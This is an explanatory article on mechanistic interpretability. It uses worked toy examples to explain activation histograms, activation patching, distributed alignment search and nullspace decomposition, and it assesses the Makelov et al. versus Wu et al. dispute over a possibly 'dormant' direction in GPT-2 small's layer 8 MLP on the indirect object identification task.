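# What activation distributions can and cannot show about causal structure in transformers

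## What is an activation distribution, and what is a causal effect inside a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, transforms these lists over many layers, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. Engineers choose the training procedure but not the computation it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that computation by examining the numbers inside the model.

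Much of the field's evidence comes from running a model on two groups of inputs, recording the numbers that some component produces, and reducing each recording to a single value. The distribution of these values over many inputs is an activation distribution. A separation between the two groups can suggest that the model uses the difference between them, and an overlap can suggest that this part of the model is idle, but such inferences are disputed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used plots of these distributions as part of their argument that a direction in a small language model was mostly dormant. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that activations alone cannot support strong causal claims. Judging that objection requires knowing what such a plot measures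 and what it would take to measure an effect instead.

### The parts of a transformer

The model keeps a vector called the residual stream at every token position. In GPT-2 small, the 12-layer OpenAI model that most of the dispute is about, this vector has 768 entries. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer's components only add to it, so at any layer it equals the initial encoding plus the sum of all earlier components' outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel, an idea taken from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

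Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, move information between positions. A head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, and adds to its own position a weighted mixture of information from those places. To say that a head "attends" to a word means that the word's weight is large. The other component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately:

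MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream vector. In GPT-2 small, the input matrix W_in expands it to 3,072 numbers. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each number separately, roughly by keeping large positive values and flattening negative ones towards zero. The output matrix W_out maps the result back to 768 numbers. The b terms are constants. The 3,072 numbers just after the nonlinearity are the layer's hidden activations, and each one is a neuron. They affect the rest of the model only through W_out.

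After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to sum to one gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. This account omits layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each component. Barez and colleagues also omit it from their equations, reasoning that neighbouring weights can absorb most of it.

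Here, an activation is the vector of numbers a component produces at one token position on one input. The state of the residual stream at a given layer is also an activation.

### A task with a known mechanism

Both sides of the dispute used indirect object identification (IOI) because people already understood this behaviour fairly well. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should continue with "Mary". John is the subject (S) and appears twice, while Mary is the indirect object (IO) and appears once. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and things.

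The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (IO) minus the logit of the wrong one (S). Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.5 means the model assigns the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, presumably because words other than the two names can also follow "to". The success rate therefore depends on the measure used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the same model and task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

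Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, of which two groups matter here. In layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), four "S-inhibition" heads add information to the final position about which name to avoid. In later layers, "name mover" heads then attend to the other name and copy it to the output. According to Makelov and colleagues, most of the information the S-inhibition heads add is about whether the name to avoid came first or second in the opening clause. The prompts can therefore be divided by name order. In ABB prompts the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John ... John"), and in BAB prompts it comes second ("John and Mary ... John"). The right answer is Mary in both examples.

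### From activations to two histograms

A direction is a vector v of length one in the space of activations. The projection of an activation h onto v is the number v·h, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A subspace is the set of all vectors you can get by scaling and adding several directions.

To keep the arithmetic small, suppose a component outputs only three numbers. Take three pairs of prompts, where the prompts in each pair differ only in the order of the names, and let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The values in this table are invented.

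| Pair | ABB activation | Projection onto v | BAB activation | Projection onto v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | (1, −2, 1) | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 5, 0) | 4 | (−1, 2, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 6, 2) | 6 | (1, 3, 2) | 3 |

The ABB prompts land at 2, 4 and 6, and the BAB prompts at −1, 1 and 3. With thousands of prompts instead of six, one would count how many from each group fall into each interval and draw two histograms, which here would overlap modestly in the middle. Along a different direction, (0, 0, 1), both groups take the values 0, 1 and 2, so the histograms coincide. Separation depends on both the component and the direction, so a component that looks uninformative along one direction may be highly informative along another.

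The simplest way to measure the distance between the two groups is to subtract their means, which gives 4 − 1 = 3. But whether 3 is large depends on the spread, since it is a very large difference if each group varies by 0.1 and a trivial one if each varies by 100. The difference also depends on the units, and would double if we measured the activations in units half as large. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group, which is 2, solves both problems and puts the groups 1.5 standard deviations apart. However, this ratio doesn't show the absolute size of the difference, so two groups whose means differ by a millionth can still score highly if the spread within each is small enough. It also doesn't show the shape of the distributions, since a group with two peaks and a group with one can have the same mean and standard deviation.

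A third measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means no consistent order, and 1 means a perfect one. In the table, the ABB prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings of an ABB prompt with a BAB prompt, giving 0.89. Barez and colleagues cite a detector that reached over 0.99 at recognising when a model's planted hidden behaviour had been triggered. Because the AUROC uses only the order of the scores, it is 1 whenever every member of the first group scores above every member of the second, however small or large the gap. It can also miss a difference in spread, since two groups with the same centre, one narrow and one wide, may give 0.5.

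All three measures use only the projections, so deleting every later layer of the model would not change them.

### Changing an activation and watching the output

A causal effect is the change in the model's output when an activation is set to a different value and the rest of the model runs with that value. To measure one, a researcher has to choose the new value and a way to score the output.

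The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes the activation. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and pointed out that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may depend on an activation's average as a kind of constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes only the information that varies across those inputs, so the choice of inputs matters. Averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that one name is repeated, which the model needs to solve the task, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names.

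Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". A researcher saves an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in", substitutes it into a run on the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, whereas ablation would disturb the model if the activation mattered for any reason, including that the sentence is in English. Patching in an activation from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate information about the prompt's language instead of the landmark.

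In the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues patched between ABB and BAB versions of the same sentence. If the patch carries over the order of the names, the name movers should now avoid the wrong one, and the model should answer "John". They scored this with the fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

A patch that does nothing has an FLDD of 0%. A patch that reduces the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.75 has an FLDD of 50%, and one that makes the two names' logits equal has an FLDD of 100%. If the FLDD is above 100%, the wrong name now has the higher logit. A negative FLDD means the patch has increased the logit difference in favor of the correct name. Makelov and colleagues report the average FLDD over many pairs.

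Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of patches after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts, in this case the subject's name. If every patch cut the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5, the FLDD would be 86% but the IIA would be zero, because the model would still choose "Mary" each time. Makelov and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues about several things, including which score deserves more trust.

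### Patching along one direction

Replacing a whole activation shows that a component matters without showing which part of it does. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction and leave everything orthogonal to it alone. With h the activation in the run under study and h' the one from the other input, the patched activation is

h_patched = h + (v·h' − v·h)v

The patch moves h along v until its projection onto v equals that of h'. For the first pair in the table, patching the ABB prompt's value into the BAB prompt raises the projection from −1 to 2, so we add 3v = (1.8, 2.4, 0) to (1, −2, 1) and get (2.8, 0.4, 1).

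What this does to the output depends on what comes next. In the simplest case the output is linear in the activation, y = w·h, where the vector w is called a readout. Write Δ = h' − h for the difference between the two activations. Then

y_patched − y = w·(h + (v·Δ)v) − w·h = (w·v)(v·Δ)

whereas replacing the whole activation changes the output by w·h' − w·h = w·Δ.

The effect of the one-direction patch is thus the product of two factors. The first, v·Δ, is how far apart the two inputs lie along v. The second, w·v, is the gain, or how much the output changes per unit of movement along v. Only the first appears in a histogram of projections. The gain comes from the weights, so plotting more prompts won't reveal it. Makelov and colleagues likewise say that a patch works only if the two prompts activate the direction differently and the direction can change the output.

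Patching along one direction and replacing the whole activation can change the output in opposite directions. Let w = (2, −1, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and Δ = (1, 3, 0). The gain along v is w·v = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and v·Δ = 3, so patching along v raises the output by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Replacing the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ = −1. The results differ because the patch along v leaves out the part of Δ orthogonal to v, (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which contributes −2.2. The effect of patching a subspace of several mutually orthogonal directions is the sum of the products (w·v)(v·Δ), with each direction's unit vector in place of v. If the directions span the entire space, the sum is w·Δ.

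The formula is exact for a single matrix, such as W_out acting on the hidden activations of an MLP, but a whole transformer is not linear. For effects further downstream, we can use the gradient of the output with respect to the activation as w. The formula then holds for small changes in the activation but may fail for large ones.

### Directions that a matrix ignores

The gain can be exactly zero. Consider a matrix with two rows and three columns, which turns three numbers into two:

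W = [ 4 −3 0 ; 0 0 1 ]

The matrix W sends h = (h₁, h₂, h₃) to (4h₁ − 3h₂, h₃), so it sends the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the table to (2.4 − 2.4, 0) = (0, 0). The nullspace of a matrix is the set of all vectors it sends to zero, and for W these are the multiples of v. The rowspace is the set of all vectors orthogonal to the nullspace. It gets its name because the rows of the matrix, here (4, −3, 0) and (0, 0, 1), span it.

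Every activation is the sum of a part in the nullspace of W and a part in its rowspace. For (1, −2, 1), the nullspace part is (−0.6, −0.8, 0) and the rowspace part is (1.6, −1.2, 1). W maps both the whole activation and the rowspace part alone to (10, 1). It also maps the patched activation (2.8, 0.4, 1) to (10, 1), even though the patch moved the projection onto v by the full distance between the two prompts.

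In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output matrix W_out has 3,072 columns and 768 rows, so its nullspace has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the MLP's hidden activation space. The hidden activations affect the rest of the model only through W_out, so setting their component in the nullspace to any value leaves the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues call such a subspace causally disconnected. The residual stream is different because many later components take their input from it. Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8 and found no subspace that was disconnected from all of these components.

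A subspace is dormant when swapping its values between real inputs makes almost no difference to the output, although some other value would change it substantially. In the linear case, a dormant direction has gain, unlike a disconnected one, but the activations from real inputs hardly differ along it, so v·Δ stays near zero. The two can look identical in a patching experiment because the output hardly changes in either case.

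### Where the directions come from

Researchers have to find v, and their methods optimise different things. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as the order of the names, from the activations. A linear probe with two classes gives a direction that separates them, but its training doesn't use the model's output. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a probe's accuracy as evidence that a property can be decoded, not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can recognise.

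Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its subspace from the results of patching. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network's two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. If the first neuron stood for p, running the network on p = 0, q = 1 and patching in that neuron's value from a run on p = 1, q = 1 should change the output to "true", but the output stays "false". If one instead rotates the coordinates back by 20 degrees and patches the first rotated coordinate, the output becomes "true". DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until patches change the output as a hypothesis predicts.

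DAS selects a subspace for its effect on the output, regardless of how the subspace produces that effect. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP to find a single direction that encodes the order of the names. They judged that the rowspace part of the resulting direction was dormant.

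## How were activation distributions used to argue that a subspace is dormant?

A patch along a direction v can work even when the separation and the gain come from different parts of v. Makelov and colleagues argued that DAS had found such a direction in GPT-2 small. On their account, one part of the direction varied with the order of the names but could not affect the output, while the other part could affect the output but barely varied. They called this an "interpretability illusion" because a researcher who looked only at the successful patch would conclude that the model normally uses the direction to track the names.

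### A network with three hidden units

They first built a network by hand in which this happens exactly. It multiplies a single number x by w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to give three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x). The output is w₂·h with w₂ = (0, 2, 1), or 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input.

The unit h₁ holds x, but its output weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected. The unit h₂ has an output weight of 2 but equals zero on every input, so it is dormant. The unit h₃ holds x and passes it on.

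Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) in the run on 1 and (5, 0, 5) in the run on 5.

| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The two activations have projections 1/√2 and 5/√2 onto it, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if we had patched h₃. This works for any pair of inputs. Patching from x′ into x sets h₂ to (x′ − x)/2, so the output becomes (x′ − x) + x = x′.

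But h₃ is still 1 after this patch. The other 4 comes from h₂, which is now 2 although it is zero on every real input. h₁ contributes all of the separation, v·Δ = 4/√2, and h₂ contributes all of the gain, w₂·v = 2/√2.

Patching h₁ and h₂ together leaves the output unchanged, even though v lies in the plane they span. The plane also contains the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2, and patching along it lowers the output by 4, which cancels the effect of v. So patching a whole subspace can have no effect even when patching single directions inside it has large effects.

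The weight of 2 on h₂ makes the match exact. If v mixes a disconnected and a dormant direction at an angle α, the patch moves the activation along the dormant direction by cos α sin α times the difference along the disconnected one. Makelov and colleagues proved that this movement is largest at 45 degrees, where the factor is one half, which the weight of 2 cancels. The proof also leads to the prediction that, in real models, the most effective directions of this kind should be about equal parts disconnected and dormant.

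Histograms of the hidden units would not show any of this. Suppose we ran the network on inputs near 1 and inputs near 5. The histograms for h₁ and h₃ would be identical because both units equal x, even though one has no effect on the output and the other determines it entirely. The histogram for h₂ would be a single spike at zero, whether or not its output weight was zero.

The labels also depend on the choice of axes. Take three new orthogonal axes: (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. The projections of h onto them are x/√2, −3x/√6 and 0, and the gains along them are √2, 0 and √3. On these axes, the supposedly illusory direction carries the whole signal, the second direction is disconnected and the third is dormant, although the network is unchanged. The 2023 version of the paper concedes that the distinction is artificial in this example. It defends the distinction in real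 models by arguing that a rotation there would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the attention heads that write to the residual stream. The argument about GPT-2 small therefore assumes that such components are the right units for an explanation.

### Two definitions

The two terms also have formal definitions, which apply even when nobody can tell from the weights what each unit does. M(x) is the model's output on input x, and M(x; U ← u) is its output on x when we set the part of a component's activation in the subspace U to u.

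U is causally disconnected if M(x; U ← u) = M(x) for every value u.

A subspace U is dormant if two conditions hold. First, if x and y are inputs drawn from the data and u is the value U takes on y, then M(x; U ← u) ≈ M(x) with high probability. Second, there is some other value u′ for which M(x; U ← u′) differs substantially from M(x).

Both definitions are based on interventions, in which someone sets U to a new value and compares the output before and after. Neither uses the distance between two groups of inputs.

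Activation distributions are relevant to the first condition for dormancy. If the values in U are the same on all inputs, swapping them changes nothing. If they are only close, we need to know the gain to tell whether the swap matters. The definition also covers any two inputs from the data, including two from the same group. Even if the ABB and BAB histograms were identical, they could be so wide that swapping values between random prompts would change the output a great deal. The second condition may concern values that never occur in the data, so a histogram of the data cannot establish it.

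The definition leaves "≈" and "substantially" open. In a real model, dormancy is a matter of degree.

### The direction in the layer 8 MLP

Makelov and colleagues looked for an illusion in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small at the last token of the prompt. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover heads, so the information about name order should be available there. But Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer to the task, so as far as anyone knew, the model did not use the information there.

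They trained DAS on several hundred pairs of prompts, and called the direction it found v_MLP. In half of the pairs the two prompts contained the same names, and in the other half all four names were different, presumably to make the search favour the order of the names over their identity. The training objective was to increase the logit difference in favour of the name that would be right if the order came from the other prompt. They tested the direction on prompts with a sentence template, names, places and objects held out of training. On these prompts the unpatched model's logit difference averaged about 3.3, and its top prediction was the right name about 91% of the time.

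They ran DAS again on the residual stream after layer 8, which gave a second direction, v_resid. To find a third direction, v_grad, they took three of the name movers and computed the gradient of the difference between the attention scores on the two names, with respect to the residual stream. They averaged this gradient over 2,000 prompts to get the direction that shifts the heads' attention between the names most per unit of movement.

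The table gives the results of patching between ABB and BAB versions of the same sentence.

| What they patched | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| v_MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| v_MLP, rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| v_MLP, nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| v_resid | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| v_resid, rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| v_resid, nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
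| v_grad | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| v_grad, rowspace part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| v_grad, nullspace part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

An FLDD of 46.7% reduces the logit difference from 3.3 to about 1.8, which leaves the right name about six times as probable as the wrong one. This is why patching v_MLP so rarely flipped the answer. Wu and colleagues regard the accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues think accuracy is the wrong score for a single component, because four heads write the information about name order and three others do most of the reading. They would not expect patching one direction in one component to flip the answer, and they consider removing almost half of the logit difference a large effect.

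The case for an illusion rests on what happened when they took v_MLP apart. They split it into a part v_null in the nullspace of the output matrix W_out and a part v_row in the rowspace. Since W_out sends v_null to zero, patching along v_MLP changes the MLP's output by

(v_null·Δ + v_row·Δ) W_out v_row

where Δ is again the difference between the two activations. The nullspace part has disappeared from the right-hand factor, which says what the MLP adds to the residual stream. But it remains in the bracket, which says how much of it the MLP adds. This is the toy network's trick: a difference that could never reach the output by itself decides how far the patch moves along a direction that does reach it.

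Removing v_null from the patch takes its contribution out of the bracket. This reduced the FLDD from 46.7% to 13.5%, so most of the effect must have come from the nullspace part. Patching v_null alone had no effect, as the algebra guarantees. Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

The remaining 13.5% of the model's preference is not negligible. The 2023 version allows for this with the caveat that the rowspace part may be only approximately dormant.

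The layer might use the information in a larger subspace, and a single direction might give a distorted view of it. The 2023 version therefore repeats the experiment with 100-dimensional subspaces. In the MLP, DAS reached an FLDD of 62% and an IIA of 13%. The paper then splits each of the 100 directions into its nullspace and rowspace parts and patches the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. The new subspace contains the old one, but the FLDD dropped to 17% and the IIA to 2%. The toy network behaves in the same way when we patch h₁ and h₂ together. In the residual stream, the equivalent change only raised the FLDD from 190% to 200%.

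So far the argument has used patching and the weights of W_out, and no activation distributions.

### What the plots added

The first plot supports the claim that the patch activates a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues projected the MLP's output onto v_grad and drew histograms for ABB and BAB prompts before and after patching v_MLP. Before the patch, the projections differed only slightly between the two prompt types. After it, they were far apart and in the opposite order. They concluded that the patch had pushed the MLP's output outside its normal range, along a direction that could steer the name movers but that the MLP hardly uses on this task.

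This is stronger evidence than an ordinary pair of histograms. Half of the data come from patched runs, so the plot shows the effect of intervening on the MLP's output. The name movers are also sensitive to v_grad by construction, and patching it has an FLDD of 111.5%. A weak separation along v_grad therefore suggests that the MLP has little influence on those heads' attention through this direction. The MLP could still affect the answer in some other way, for example through different heads.

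A second plot comes closest to an argument for dormancy from activations alone. It shows activations from unpatched ABB and BAB prompts projected onto the nullspace and rowspace parts of v_MLP, each rescaled to length one. The nullspace part separates the two groups of prompts more than the rowspace part does. Both histograms have a horizontal axis from −1.5 to 3, but the vertical axis runs to about 140 examples per bar for the nullspace part and to 500 for the rowspace part, which suggests that the rowspace values are bunched much more tightly. Makelov and colleagues inferred that the rowspace part is dormant relative to the nullspace part, and so that v_MLP has roughly the structure of the toy network's direction. The lengths of the two parts before rescaling, about 0.65 and 0.75 in the 2023 version, also fit this structure because they are close to the equal mix that the proof predicts.

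The 2023 version already lists this comparison as one of two checks for an illusion: patching the rowspace part alone, then comparing how widely the examples spread along each part. In the results, the histograms appear under "Further validations of the illusion", after the table of patching results and the plot of the MLP's output. The paper does not base its claim that the rowspace part is dormant on the overlap between two histograms alone.

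The histograms alone don't establish that the rowspace part is dormant. They show that it varies less with name order, but it could still matter if its gain were high or if the smaller variation were still large enough. The patching experiment addresses both points by measuring the product of difference and gain directly, which gives 13.5%. The histograms help explain this small number by showing that the rowspace part has little natural variation. Low gain can't be the reason, because all of v_MLP's gain comes from the rowspace part, so patching the whole of v_MLP would also have had little effect.

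### A direction that passed the same tests

The test would tell us little if removing the nullspace part eliminated the effect of every direction DAS finds. The residual-stream direction is the comparison case, and Makelov and colleagues argue that it is faithful to how the model works.

They had to adapt the test first, because every part of the residual stream after layer 8 is read by some downstream component. They combined the query matrices of three name mover heads, which the heads use to read the last position and determine where to attend. The rowspace of the combined matrix has 192 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and they treated the remaining dimensions as the nullspace. Removing the part of v_resid in this nullspace lowered the FLDD only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Patching the nullspace part alone had an FLDD of 13.9%, compared with zero for the true nullspace of the MLP.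 A nonzero effect is to be expected, because components other than those three heads also read the residual stream.

They also plotted ABB and BAB prompts projected onto v_resid and v_grad, and both directions separated the groups well. They wanted a faithful direction to discriminate strongly between the two kinds of prompt and to line up with what later components read. The histograms address only the first requirement. For the second, the 2023 version reports a cosine similarity of about 0.78 between v_resid and v_grad (1 means the same direction), against about 0.03 for two random directions in a space this large. It also reports that 91% of the length of v_resid lies in the name movers' rowspace, compared with about half for a random direction.

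They also examined which components write to v_resid. They projected the output of each attention head and each MLP in layers 5 to 8 onto it, and only the S-inhibition heads, not the layer 8 MLP, gave different values for ABB and BAB prompts. This evidence also comes from activations, but it is more useful because patching had already shown that the direction matters, and the projections show where the variation along it comes from. The result also agrees with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by other means.

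One reason to trust the residual stream more is that everything earlier layers contribute at the last position has to pass through it, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch. With an MLP's hidden activations, the real signal can bypass them along the residual stream while the patch adds a false one, just as h₃ kept its old value in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running methods such as DAS at bottlenecks like the residual stream, and checking the results with more than the effect on the final output.

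v_MLP stands out in the table because most of its effect disappears when its nullspace part is removed. It also had a larger effect than the whole MLP (46.7% against −8%), but a part having a larger effect than the whole is not enough to identify an illusion. v_resid also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), and *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes such excesses largely to training objectives that reward larger effects.

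### Random weights, and the possibility of cancellation

The layer 8 MLP might still contribute to the task in a way that Wang and colleagues missed. To test how much the MLP's learned weights matter, Makelov and colleagues built a second MLP with random weights, chosen so that its output was the same size as the real one's. Replacing the real MLP might have made the model produce nonsense, so they left it in place and ran the random one beside it. They trained DAS on the random MLP's hidden activations, and added to the real MLP's output only the difference that patching made to the random MLP's output.

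In the random MLP, DAS found a direction that reduced the logit difference more than v_MLP had. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the patch must work because of where the layer sits in the network. Information about name order flows into the layer, and its output can reach the name movers. This is strong evidence that we can infer very little about what an MLP has learned from the fact that DAS finds an effective direction in it. It is weaker evidence about the real layer 8 MLP, because a method that would succeed whether or not the layer is idle cannot show that it is idle.

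The 2023 version considers a rival explanation, that the MLP may contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names but push the output in opposite directions, so that they cancel when someone patches the whole layer. This explanation fits the same facts in the toy network, where h₁ and h₂ can equally well be described as the two directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 with opposite effects. Whole components also cancel in this task, where some "negative" heads work against the right answer. The team still thought cancellation between subspaces was less likely. Random weights produce effective directions too, which suggests that the directions are a product of linear algebra. Strong contributions that cancel almost exactly also seem unlikely to be common. And if every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, it would be surprising for the model to use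 them all.

These are plausibility arguments, and the experiments on GPT-2 small do not settle the question. The experiments show that the effect of v_MLP depends on variation that cannot reach the output in normal operation. Whether the direction is an illusion or an unusual description of something real depends partly on whether one accepts MLPs and attention heads as the units of explanation. The team found the same pattern in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, when they patched directions to change which fact it recalled. They expect the pattern to be widespread because MLPs generally contain much information that the task does not need.

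### What changed in the published version

The version that Makelov and colleagues published at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, adds Atticus Geiger as a fourth author. Geiger led the work that introduced DAS and is also an author of the reply by Wu and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues had already thanked Geiger in the 2023 version for "thoughtful pushback on framing". The conference version still describes an illusion and dormant pathways, and its patching results are the same.

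Much of the difference is in length, and the conference paper refers readers to the 2023 version as the full one. The conference paper moves the toy network to an appendix, where h₂ has a weight of −2 and the misleading direction is (1, −1, 0)/√2, with the same result. It omits the experiments with 100-dimensional subspaces, the discussion of cancellation, and most of the argument about which units an explanation should use. The last omission is unfortunate because the use of the word "illusion" depends on that argument.

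Some of the changes could mislead anyone who reads only the conference paper. The caption of its results table says that a higher score means a less successful patch and that 100% means no change, which contradicts the formula in the text and would reverse the findings. The introduction suggests that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. In the 2023 version, the team tested DAS on a dataset with only two names and found signs of overfitting, but the resulting directions in other layers had smaller effects than they expected.

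The description of the histograms for the two parts of v_MLP also changed slightly. The 2023 version describes the nullspace part as "significantly more discriminating" between ABB and BAB prompts, while the conference paper describes it as "significantly more activated by the position information". Both versions conclude from this that the rowspace part is dormant relative to the nullspace part. Both present the histograms after the patching results, though the conference paper moves them to an appendix.

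## Does the objection to that argument succeed?

The objection is right as a general rule, but it affects only a small part of the case against v_MLP. In one short section of their reply, Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues concluded from the histograms of v_MLP's two parts that the rowspace is mostly dormant and that the nullspace projection drives the effect. They object that "analysis solely based on activations cannot support strong causal claims about model structures".

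Their evidence is an earlier study, by some of the same people, of neurons whose activations correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on the model's predictions. This is a good reason not to infer a large effect from a wide separation. The argument about the rowspace part instead infers a small effect from a narrow separation. That inference is more reliable, since a patch does nothing when the difference is exactly zero. But the rowspace difference is only small, and a high gain could turn a small difference into a large effect.

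Loose wording in the original paper probably added to the disagreement. Makelov and colleagues write that the disconnected (nullspace) component of v_MLP drives the effect, and a little later that the rowspace component drives it. These statements can both be true, because the nullspace component supplies most of the difference while the rowspace component supplies all of the gain. But anyone who read the first statement next to the histograms could easily think the team had inferred an effect from a separation, when the claim actually rested on the patching results.

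### The two halves of dormancy

The definition of dormancy has an observable half (the values in the subspace vary little on real inputs) and a causal half (some other value would change the output). A histogram bears only on the observable half, and even there, what counts as little depends on the gain. Suppose we change the toy network so that h₂ holds x/100 and has an output weight of 100, and set the other two output weights to zero. The network still copies its input, since 100 × x/100 = x, but now only h₂ affects the output. Because h₁ still equals x, the histogram of h₂ would look like a spike at zero on an axis wide enough to show h₁. It would therefore be wrong to call h₂ dormant relative to h₁, which no longer has any effect on the output.

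For v_MLP, the patching experiments provide the causal evidence that the histograms lack. W_out maps the nullspace part of v_MLP to zero, so patching along v_MLP has exactly the same effect as moving the activation along the rowspace part alone. The two main patching results therefore test the same rowspace direction. Setting the activation's component along that direction to its value on the other prompt removes 13.5% of the logit difference, which tests how much the direction's natural variation matters. Patching along the whole of v_MLP moves the activation further in that direction and removes 46.7%, which shows that other values also change the output. If the later layers respond roughly in proportion, this larger move is about 3.5 times the ordinary difference between the two prompts.

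So the team measured both halves of dormancy by intervening, and the weights alone are enough to prove that the nullspace part is disconnected. The objection does apply to the sentence in which they call the rowspace part "dormant" relative to the nullspace part, because the only support they cite there is the pair of histograms. The argument doesn't need that sentence or the figure. It does rely on the 13.5% effect, and someone who thinks that is too large for a dormant direction has a better objection than the one about histograms.

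### A correct direction that looks like an illusion

A counterexample in the toy network does more damage. Wu and colleagues take the direction that everyone agrees is the right one, (0, 0, 1), which is the hidden unit that carries x to the output. They then split it in the same way that Makelov and colleagues split v_MLP. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the rowspace is the line through (0, 2, 1), and the split is

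(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The nullspace part comes first. Its gain is 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0.

Rescaled to length one, as in the histograms for v_MLP, this direction's nullspace part is (0, −0.447, 0.894) and its rowspace part is (0, 0.894, 0.447). The inputs 1 and −1 give the hidden units (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1). Their projections are ±0.894 onto the nullspace part and ±0.447 onto the rowspace part, so the nullspace part separates the two inputs twice as widely. Makelov and colleagues offered this same pattern as further support for an illusion, but here it appears for the correct direction.

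The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, shows the pattern less clearly. Its nullspace part is (0.707, 0.141, −0.283) and its rowspace part is (0, 0.566, 0.283). After rescaling, the projections are ±0.548 and ±0.447, a ratio of only about 1.2. We would pick the wrong direction as the illusion if we judged by the histograms alone.

To make their case, Wu and colleagues instead patched only the rowspace part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The hidden units differ by (4, 0, 4) between the two runs, and the dot product of that difference with the rowspace part is 0.8. The patch therefore adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), and the output becomes 2 × 0.32 + 1.16 = 1.8. Patching the whole direction would have given 5. The rowspace part keeps only 20% of the effect, so by this test the correct direction is an illusion.

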